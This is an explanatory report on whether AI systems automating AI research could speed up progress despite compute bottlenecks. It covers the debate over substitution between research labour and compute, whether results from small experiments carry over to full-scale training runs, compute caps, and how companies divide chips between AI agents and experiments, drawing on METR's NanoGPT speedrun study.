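The argument fails for near-frontier experiments because the frontier run uses the better algorithms too, so A cancels out of the ratio E/T. A company could avoid this by holding the capability of its largest model constant for a while. It would keep experimenting at that level with less and less compute, then apply what it learned to a larger model. How well this would work depends on whether findings from small experiments carry over to full-sized runs.

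Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer experiments near that scale, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. The argument is weaker for a single company, because the leading companies may have kept up their number of near-frontier experiments by spending more. A company that splits its compute equally between experiments and its final training run can do 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size, whether the final run costs $1 million or $100 million.

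### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt argues that the formula gives absurd results when applied from other starting points. A company with today's compute and a single researcher, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed, could assume equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 and conclude that adding researchers would never make its progress more than 5.7 times as fast. Real companies with the same chips already progress much faster than that limit would allow. A company with today's researchers and only an abacus could use the same formula to conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

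The ceiling is meaningful only if neither input is already scarce relative to the other. Greenblatt thinks it would be an astonishing coincidence if they were in balance today. Compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, while research labour has grown by three or four. If ρ were −0.4, and compute had grown 100-fold from a balanced start while labour stayed fixed, labour would now be the scarce input, and adding enough of it could speed up research about 144 times. A low σ also implies that compute's share of budgets should have shrunk as chips got cheaper, but companies have spent more and more on compute.

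Davidson accepted this as a strong objection when E is raw compute, and moved his estimate of ρ further towards 0. He still defends the equal weights. He argues that neither input can be nearly worthless at the margin, because companies pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute. He also thinks the objection is weaker when E is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has not grown by orders of magnitude and companies have to spend more on compute just to stop it from falling.

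Greenblatt sees one way to defend a low ceiling on how much labour can speed up research, which is to assume that labour's contribution is capped but compute's is not. More compute would always speed up research, while labour could multiply its pace only up to a certain point, beyond which nobody can design experiments any better. He finds it odd that extra labour would then eventually become worthless if compute and labour grew together for long enough. Davidson finds this less odd, since nobody may be able to learn anything from experiments below a certain size, but he doubts that such a limit would matter before research had become ten times faster.

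Greenblatt also compares OpenAI with an imaginary company that has the same resources, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and are at best about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses that this company would progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff all thought ten times faster and were as good as OpenAI's best should progress about ten times faster. It would be surprising if the returns to better researchers ran out at exactly the level humans have reached.

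The comparison is a good argument against a sharp limit just above the human level, but a weaker one against gradually diminishing returns. If labour and compute have equal weights and ρ is −0.4, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort about 4.1-fold, while raising it tenfold increases effort only 2.4-fold. Returns diminish smoothly through the human level in this case, yet with compute fixed, no amount of labour can raise effort more than 5.7-fold.

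### Early and late bottlenecks

Davidson expects limited compute to matter late in an explosion but not to prevent one. He argues that a ρ of −0.2 differs little from a ρ of 0 until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. In the table above, the gap is already threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold, which could make a takeoff last three years instead of one. He puts the probability that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware at 10 to 40 percent, which is higher than the manufacturing estimates would justify.

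The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give a similar result when compute is fixed, since their return of 0.32 would have to be about three times higher for the loop to sustain itself. If research labour rises by only 0.6 percent for each percent of algorithmic efficiency, which is roughly what Anthropic engineers' estimates of their own productivity imply, the return is 0.19 and would have to be about five times higher.

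Holding compute fixed lowers the result of that calculation by a factor of three. Without that constraint, the same figures would put the loop at a little under 0.6, not far from sustaining itself. If better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, Naam's gap should therefore be much smaller. Naam allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

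### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a scenario. In the scenario, 30 AI copies with the same skills replace each employee at a company, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human, giving the company 900 times the research labour. The company gets enough extra compute to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate.

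The researchers first considered how much faster the copies would have finished a project of their own that had lasted at least a month, and what would have limited the speedup. They then estimated how long the company would need for the amount of AI progress that normally takes three, ten or 30 years. Their estimates of the overall pace were between 2 and 20 times faster, and they stressed how unsure they were.

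Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said his or her company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. They expected the copies to help most with small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. Large experiments would gain less, because teams usually fix the bugs in small trial runs first.

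The researchers disagreed about how much better the experiments could get. One thought that many humans already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the copies might pick more of those. One researcher also expected a significant efficiency gain if no experiment rested on a misguided question, a mistake that people often notice only when they look at the results. They also disagreed about whether better management would help, since companies already work hard to keep their chips busy on large runs.

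One researcher would have put most of the AI copies to work writing training data. These copies would work on problems in large teams and produce better output together than any single model could, and the company would train the next model to imitate that output. Compute for inference and training would then limit progress more than compute for experiments would.

The interview answers imply values of ρ across almost the whole disputed range. With equal weights and λ at 1, a twofold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −1, near the bottom of economists' estimates, while a 20-fold speed-up implies about −0.07, near the top of Davidson's range. The interviews support the view that compute would hold research back, since even the most optimistic answer is far below a 900-fold speed-up, but they don't show whether the bottleneck would be mild or severe.

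The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since it consists of five people the interviewers knew through their professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The five gave their answers before AI agents did much research, and they were considering a company whose compute kept growing. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, they might well have given lower numbers, especially for the 30 years' worth of progress.

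## Small experiments and full-scale training runs

The researchers Forethought interviewed expected AI copies to help most with small experiments. How much that would speed up progress depends on how often results from small models also hold for the largest one.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

In a scaling study, a company fits a curve to the results from a ladder of increasingly large models and extends it to the size of the planned run. For pretraining, the curve is usually a scaling law of this form:

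loss = e + b·T^(−α)

Here, T is the compute of any run on the ladder. The constant e is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, while b and α describe how fast the rest shrinks. For example, with e at 1.9, b at 86.2 and α at 0.093, the loss is 4.7 for a run of 10^16 operations and 3.7 for one of 10^18, and the predicted loss at 10^20 is 3.1. To compare two training methods, researchers fit a curve for each and check which curve is lower at the planned size.

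In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure with agents that learn to play two simple video games. They tried 49 combinations of training settings on models of four sizes, at seven compute budgets between 10^14 and 10^17 operations. They fitted curves to the runs up to 10^16 operations and used them to predict the best settings for 10^17. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in one game and 63.5 in the other, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings they found by searching. They then used the curves to configure a run of 10^19 operations, which set a new record on the harder game.

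Game scores did not follow a predictable curve, so the researchers had to convert them into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The ladder also took a lot of compute. Each small run used at most a hundredth of the record run's compute, but every setting was repeated five times, and the search at 10^17 operations alone used about ten times as much compute as the record run. Part of that search served only to check the predictions, so a company could run a smaller search.

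### How many experiments a budget buys

Suppose a company has ten times as much compute for research as for its final training run, a little above OpenAI's ratio in 2024. It could run ten full-scale experiments, or 10,000 that each use a thousandth as much compute.

Small experiments may lose their advantage as models grow. In the table, research compute and the compute for the final training run both grow fourfold a year.

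| Smallest informative test | Tests today | Tests after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same size | 10,000 | 640,000 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 10,000 | 41,000 |
| Grows fourfold a year, like the final run | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the last row, which is the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the company has 64 times the compute but can't run any more tests than before. In a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, the number of tests can grow only if the smallest informative test shrinks, for instance because AI researchers design better tests.

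Companies can also run experiments at several sizes. If a company had three times the compute of a final run for research, it could test 1,000 ideas at a thousandth of full size, try the best 30 at a thirtieth, and combine the winners in one full-sized trial run. Each stage would take about as much compute as one final run. However, the company may discard ideas in the first stage that perform poorly in small models but would work well in large ones.

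### Innovations that gain value with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the value of past innovations depended on scale. They first took a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range had the largest effect, cutting the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimizer (the rule that updates the model during training) cut it by a factor of 1.67 and rotary embeddings by 1.44, while changing the learning-rate schedule had almost no effect.

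Together, the tested changes, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements that couldn't be tested brought the total to about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for roughly the same period.

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The transformer's curve, used in the example above, has an α of 0.093, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM's. Because the slopes differ, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, even if nobody invents anything new. The advantage was 7.9-fold among the weakest models they compared, 29-fold among better ones, and 352-fold when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023.

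The other innovation that depended on scale was a new rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into model size. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. The two rules work about equally well at the scales Kaplan tested, but the Chinchilla rule needs less compute in larger runs. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a developer following the old rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following the new rule at 2023 budgets, and more than 40 times as much for a run of 10^25 operations. Later studies traced the old rule partly to the small size of Kaplan's models, so extrapolation from small runs misled the field in this case too.

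The reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88 percent of it, measured in logarithms.

This is why measured progress is faster at large scale. A company that trains with more compute every year benefits from a widening gap between new and old designs, and the usual methods count that widening as new algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the results, reports that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute but every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 operations. Almost all of that slower gain came from the transformer. Measured progress depends just as much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger modern models that all use the same algorithms. The models' efficiency seems to grow 63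 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

The totals are uncertain because they are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the two slopes by up to 25 percent in either direction gives total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or test improvements in data.

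The results also don't show that researchers need large runs to discover such innovations. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017, and were enough to reveal the difference in slope. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they warn that some algorithms could make small models worse and large ones better. A quick test on a small model would reject such an algorithm.

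### Two explanations for the bias towards scale

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give two explanations for these findings, which lead to different forecasts for a takeoff with fixed compute. The usual assumption is that capability depends only on effective compute:

capability = A·T

As an extreme alternative in which algorithms inherently need scale, they propose

capability = min(A, T)·T

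If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone doesn't increase capability, because training runs are too small to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling both quadruples it. Under this equation, capability can't rise above T² while T is fixed, no matter how good the algorithms AI researchers find.

The second explanation is that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were looking for them. Compute was growing quickly, so a method that only helped small models would soon have been useless. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. If this explanation is right, progress on fixed chips could be much faster than the historical record suggests.

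We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because compute never stopped growing. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is some evidence for the second explanation, because people kept finding ways to cut training time at a fixed and fairly modest level of capability. But faster chips also reduce training time, so algorithms may not account for all of the fall.

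Forethought adds that scale may make good algorithms easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin at current scale. If so, more compute can partly make up for poor judgement about which ideas to pursue. Forethought also notes that if each level of compute makes a different set of algorithms possible, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find at the next level. A takeoff that began after another large build-up of chips could then go faster or slower than the historical rate implies.

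### Advances that depend on compute and advances that don't

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help models of any size, and compute-dependent ones, which do little for small models or even harm them. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), including Josephson, report the underlying experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They added several techniques to small versions of GPT-2 and measured the factor by which each raised algorithmic efficiency.

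| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three techniques as compute-independent and the last two, which simplify attention, as compute-dependent. The last two did improve with model size. In the larger model, both reached a slightly lower loss than the unmodified model in the same number of steps, so their true gains should be at least 1. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. Josephson's article mentions only the gain of 3.5. The runs stopped after 50,000 steps, while fully training GPT-2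 takes about 600,000, so the figures may partly reflect how quickly each technique helps early in training.

Josephson's main conclusion therefore relies more on published results for larger models. Sanderson and colleagues use these results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 1.7 for rotary embeddings, and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances may account for about 99 percent of the cumulative gain. If so, the speed of a takeoff would depend on how easily AI systems could find more such advances.

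Davidson objected that algorithmic progress continued even as the world could run fewer experiments near frontier scale. Josephson replies that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are small only by the standards of leading companies, and are probably large enough to show which compute-dependent ideas are promising. Josephson thus concedes that discovery doesn't require full-sized runs. The reply also suggests that the minimum size of an informative experiment grows over time, though perhaps more slowly than the size of frontier training runs.

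### What published innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute for all the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The experiments in the transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could now perform in about 32 hours at 35 percent utilisation. The most demanding innovation, a method for predicting several words at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 operations.

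These amounts of compute are small compared with a final training run. Josephson gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations at the same utilisation. The experiments for all 36 innovations total about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 4 percent of that run. Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3 used less than 0.2 percent of the run's compute.

By contrast, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other development compute in 2024 as on final runs. Barnett's method leaves out much of what could explain the difference, including failed ideas that never appeared in a paper, later tests of whether an innovation still works at scale, anything the companies kept secret, and all of post-training. The catalogue is good evidence that researchers can often find and first demonstrate an idea with little compute, but it doesn't measure what a company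 spends to turn the idea into a better frontier model.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware, since a method for coordinating thousands of chips can't be tested on just a few.

For the others, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold. This matches the middle row of the table of budgets above, in which the number of tests researchers can run rises, but much more slowly than research compute. However, the trend shows how much compute researchers used, and they may have used more simply because they had more.

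### Consequences for compute caps

Governments could cap the compute available for research or the size of training runs, and Barnett's catalogue of algorithmic innovations concerns the first kind of cap. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or to the capacity of eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. But if the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, so a cap below that level might have more effect.

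Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress by making the biggest breakthroughs harder to find and confirm, while smaller improvements continue. He cites DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on restricted chips, less than a tenth of the hours for Llama 3.1. But he adds that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques were compute-dependent.

Gundlach and colleagues' results are more relevant to a cap on training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run of that size after five years would match a run 243 times larger with today's algorithms, which is one reason the proposal would also restrict research. If efficiency at a fixed scale doubles only every 13 months, the increase is about 25-fold, so the cap would stay effective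 for longer and there would be less need to restrict research. The cap would become ineffective sooner if researchers responded to it by improving algorithms for small runs, as in Cunningham and colleagues' second explanation.

Some plans would let training compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to work less well than people thought, because larger training runs would keep making good algorithms easier to spot.

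Barnett's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer took little compute to invent, but it has become more valuable as training runs have grown. Only an extremely strict cap on research compute would have prevented its invention, while a cap on the size of training runs would have removed most of its benefit.

### Whether small results still transfer

Some results fail to transfer because the small experiment was badly designed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers and finds that many claimed speed-ups came from poor tuning of the standard method. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, even the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as the well-tuned standard method. But in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues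 (2025) got a speed-up of about 1.4 times in models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the training settings correctly for each size, though the speed-up quickly vanished when they adjusted them incorrectly.

Work on data has a similar problem. Data teams at leading companies routinely use small models to choose training data for large ones. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 data recipes with a model of 125 million parameters and again with one of a billion. At a common learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the rankings disagreed badly. When the small model used a very low learning rate, the correlation between the rankings rose above 0.95. Skilled research labour can clearly replace some compute here, since a better test at the same small size made many larger tests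 unnecessary.

Other failures are harder to fix. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of web pages with and without standard quality filters. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered pages after many passes through them. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the whole web collection, dropping the filters could produce better models from about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Filtering is therefore still right for current models, but a company that relied only on small tests wouldn't notice when that changed. Rankings can also reverse between models with much smaller differences in size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026),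 a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes through the same text than with 24, while the reverse was true for one with 80 million.

The evidence is weakest for reinforcement learning, where companies have recently added a lot of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how language models improve with this kind of training. Some methods that looked better at first levelled off at a lower score. For stable methods, they could fit an S-shaped curve to the first part of a run and predict the rest. In their largest run, they predicted the result at 100,000 GPU-hours from the first 50,000. This is a twofold extrapolation for the same model, a much smaller step than predicting a large model's results from a model a thousandth of its size. Their usual tests took up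 to 16,000 GPU-hours each, so the largest run used as much compute as about six tests of that size.

Results are harder to predict when the model's size changes. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that an online reinforcement learning method performed best at 1.5 billion parameters, but the method that performed worst at that size was the best at 7 billion. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), when models were rewarded only for complete success, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved little early in training, while a 7-billion-parameter model learned quickly.

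Small models can be useless for testing reinforcement learning methods. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success, so the model has to succeed sometimes. If a large model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, a batch of 16 attempts has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one success. If a small model solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16 percent, and researchers would learn almost nothing about the training method. They can give the small model easier tasks, but then they have to assume that the method works equally well on hard ones.

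Zheng and colleagues' success with games shows that prediction over a hundredfold range is possible in reinforcement learning. But the best model size did not rise steadily with compute in the harder game, and they doubt that every environment has scaling laws. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that small runs alone can't establish whether their results hold at larger scale. Researchers therefore need to check with larger runs at least occasionally.

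### Changes that interfere with each other

A test of one component can also mislead because components affect each other. Multiplying the separate gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations predicts that a modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but the measured factor was 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, which would make the modern engine seem more important than it is.

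Interference isn't always this strong. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48. Interference can also depend on the rest of the model's design. *OmniOpt* (2026) tests two refinements to an optimizer called Muon. In standard transformers of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, using both worked better than using either alone. In a model with a different form of attention, the gains no longer added together.

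Testing every combination of candidate changes soon becomes impossible. Ten changes can be tested one at a time in ten experiments, but they form 1,024 combinations. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then removed one at a time, which needs only one run per component, though each run took 16,000 GPU-hours. An end-to-end experiment tests the exact combination a company plans to release, so it also captures effects that nobody thought to look for. AI researchers could reduce the number of combinations worth trying, but a company would still need some large runs to find out whether the chosen one works.

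## Dividing compute between AI researchers and experiments

AI researchers run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments they design, so a company with a fixed research budget has to choose whether to spend more on AI researchers or on experiments.

### The best split

Call the research budget B, measured in compute, and leave out final training runs and customers. Then

B = K + E

where K runs AI researchers and E runs experiments. Suppose AI systems do all the research labour, and each unit of compute can run s AI researchers, so L = s·K. In Whitfill and Wu's model, s is A/c. With the Cobb-Douglas form, research effort is

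F = E^ε·(s·K)^(1−ε)

A small extra unit of K raises effort by the fraction (1 − ε)/K, and a small extra unit of E raises it by ε/E. If one of these is larger, the company gains by moving chips to that use. The best split makes them equal, which happens when

K = (1 − ε)·B and E = ε·B

The compute budget should be divided between AI researchers and experiments so that each gets a share equal to its exponent. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which would put 55 percent of the budget into AI researchers. He also finds exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, so the best share for AI researchers could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Ho and Whitfill's central figure of two thirds for compute implies about 33 percent for AI researchers.

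Small mistakes in dividing compute reduce research effort only slightly. If the best share for experiments (K) is 55 percent, a company that gives them only 30 percent loses 13 percent of its research effort, and one that gives them 10 percent loses nearly half.

The best split doesn't depend on s. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute, the company runs twice as many on the same chips, which raises effort by 46 percent when B is fixed and ε is 0.45. The condition for an explosion is still (1 − ε)·r > 1, so dividing the chips well raises effort once but doesn't strengthen the feedback loop.

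Greenblatt's exponent for labour applies to employees who do everything faster, whereas inference compute is often used to run more copies in parallel. He considers extra workers much less useful than faster ones. If doubling the number of AI researchers is worth only a 41 percent increase in their speed, the exponent on K falls from 0.55 to 0.275, and K's best share of the budget falls to 38 percent.

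### When thinking and testing are complements

With the more general formula, in which σ can differ from 1, the best ratio is

K/E = ((1 − γ)/γ)^σ·s^(σ−1)

The last factor makes the split depend on how much compute each AI researcher needs. In the table, γ is 0.5 and the company starts by dividing its compute equally. The compute needed to run each AI researcher then falls by a factor of 100, while experiments take as much compute as before.

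| σ | Best share for AI researchers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 91% |

If σ is below 1, the company should give AI researchers a smaller share of its compute as each one takes less compute to run. Similarly, a bakery whose bakers accept much lower wages would spend a smaller share of its budget on them, since it needs more ovens before it can use many more bakers. In the extreme case, where researchers and experiments must be used in fixed proportions, almost all the research compute eventually goes to experiments. But if better algorithms also cut the compute needed for experiments by the same factor, the split stays at 50 percent whatever σ is.

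### While people still do part of the work

Human researchers use no inference compute, so a company that employs many of them has less reason to pay for AI labour. Let H be the number of human researchers, and suppose that AI researchers can replace them one for one, so L = H + s·K. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the best share becomes

K/B = (1 − ε) − ε·H/(s·B)

or zero if that is negative. The quantity s·B is the number of AI researchers the company could run if it stopped all experiments.

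| AI researchers the whole budget could run, per human | Best share for K if ε is 0.45 | Best share for K if ε is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 51% | 27% |
| 100 | 55% | 33% |

When AI researchers are weak or take a lot of compute to run, the company should use none. Once they pass a threshold, the best share of compute to give them rises sharply, reaching most of its final value after a further tenfold improvement. We should therefore expect a sudden boom in inference for AI researchers when agents become good enough to use, and this boom would be little evidence about whether experiments will later become the bottleneck.

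### How much compute the agents get

OpenAI's use of agents has followed this pattern. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share therefore doubled about every 27 days, and it must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent.

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000. The company's chart shows the median at about $50 in April and $150 in June, then climbing steeply from late July (Willison, 2026). Willison's best guess is that the climb began when employees got access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model made it worth giving agents more compute, as in the table above.

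OpenAI hasn't published the share, but a rough estimate is possible. If spending per researcher follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape common in such data, the two figures imply an average of almost $4,000 a day. Assuming 2,000 researchers and 250 working days, that comes to $2 billion a year, or about 8 percent of the $25 billion that OpenAI would spend on R&D compute in 2026 if R&D gets half of the total. The true share is probably lower, because this estimate uses customer prices, which include a profit margin.

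Even 8 percent is far below the 33 to 55 percent that the formula gives as the best share once AI does all the research. Humans still do some of the research at OpenAI, and the gap can be used to estimate how much an agent's work is worth relative to a human's. The research organisation gets 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If those take 8 percent of the budget, the whole budget would provide about 39 agent-workdays per human workday. For 8 percent to be the best share, an agent-workday would have to be worth only about 2.5 percent of a human workday if ε is 0.45, or 7 percent if ε is two thirds.

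Those values look low for agents that can complete tasks of several hours. OpenAI may still be adjusting, since a share that doubles every month is presumably some way from where the company wants it. But the values that matter here are for one more agent-workday, which can be worth much less than the average if researchers have already handed over the most suitable work. In either case, the share can't keep growing at this rate, because 8 percent doubling every 27 days would pass 100 percent in a little over three months.

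Most of the agents' work is still implementing ideas. In OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' output, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. That category has grown since, as have technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning remains a minimal fraction. Using agents this way increases the demand for experiments. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a lot.

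Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee its agents.

### What agents and people achieve per dollar

To choose the split well, a company needs to know what agents achieve with their compute. METR measured this in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants may change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

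METR first estimated how much human labor progress takes. Two of the most prolific contributors reported spending 140 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and settled on 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1 percent gain. METR warns that this estimate is very uncertain and probably too low, since it leaves out earlier research that contributors built on and much of the time they spent thinking.

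METR then had six AI models try to improve on the record from March 2026, giving each up to $10,000 for inference and experiments over five days. It used the results to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than human researchers on budgets below this horizon and less on budgets above it.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains did not show up when METR reran their final programs. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and a final gain of about 1.5 percent, which people would have needed roughly $3,750 to match. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent, which people would have needed roughly $2,500 to match.

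The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, and the agents' own inference made up the rest. For the two human contributors, experiments were only about 7 percent of the cost. Each contributor spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, or around $280 per record, while the labour for a record cost $3,600 (24 hours at $150 an hour).

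If σ is below 1, the formula predicts a shift towards experiments as labour gets cheaper. METR offers a more mundane explanation, that the agents wasted compute. They had 32 H100s available throughout and ran many experiments because they could. The contributors mostly tried out ideas on a single chip and moved to eight only for the final tests. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

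The agents seem to have had the same bottleneck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked some of them, especially GPT-5.5's faster data loading. He would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's.

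NanoGPT is a favourable case for the view that labour matters more than compute, because a test takes less than two minutes. Testing a change to pretraining on a frontier model may cost a company millions of dollars. The study also measures agents working alone, and people who use agents may do better than either people or agents alone.

### Why the agents' gains run out

Running an agent twice doesn't give twice the gain, even if the agent beats a human on a budget of $1,000. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, this is because improvements are like apples on a tree, and an agent can reach only certain kinds. It picks those quickly and cheaply, so most of them are gone by the second run, while people can still reach the rest.

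The model predicts that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. It also predicts that an agent's advantage shrinks with the amount of work other agents have already done, but not with the amount people have done. This effect may have hurt the agents in METR's study, whose starting point already included at least one improvement found by AI.

Opus 4.8's run shows how quickly returns can fall. By definition, its gain at the $3,300 horizon was about 1.3 percent. The remaining $6,700 or so added only about 0.2 percentage points, which human researchers would have achieved for around $500. A company tracking its returns would have stopped the agent long before the money ran out and spent the rest on human researchers or other experiments.

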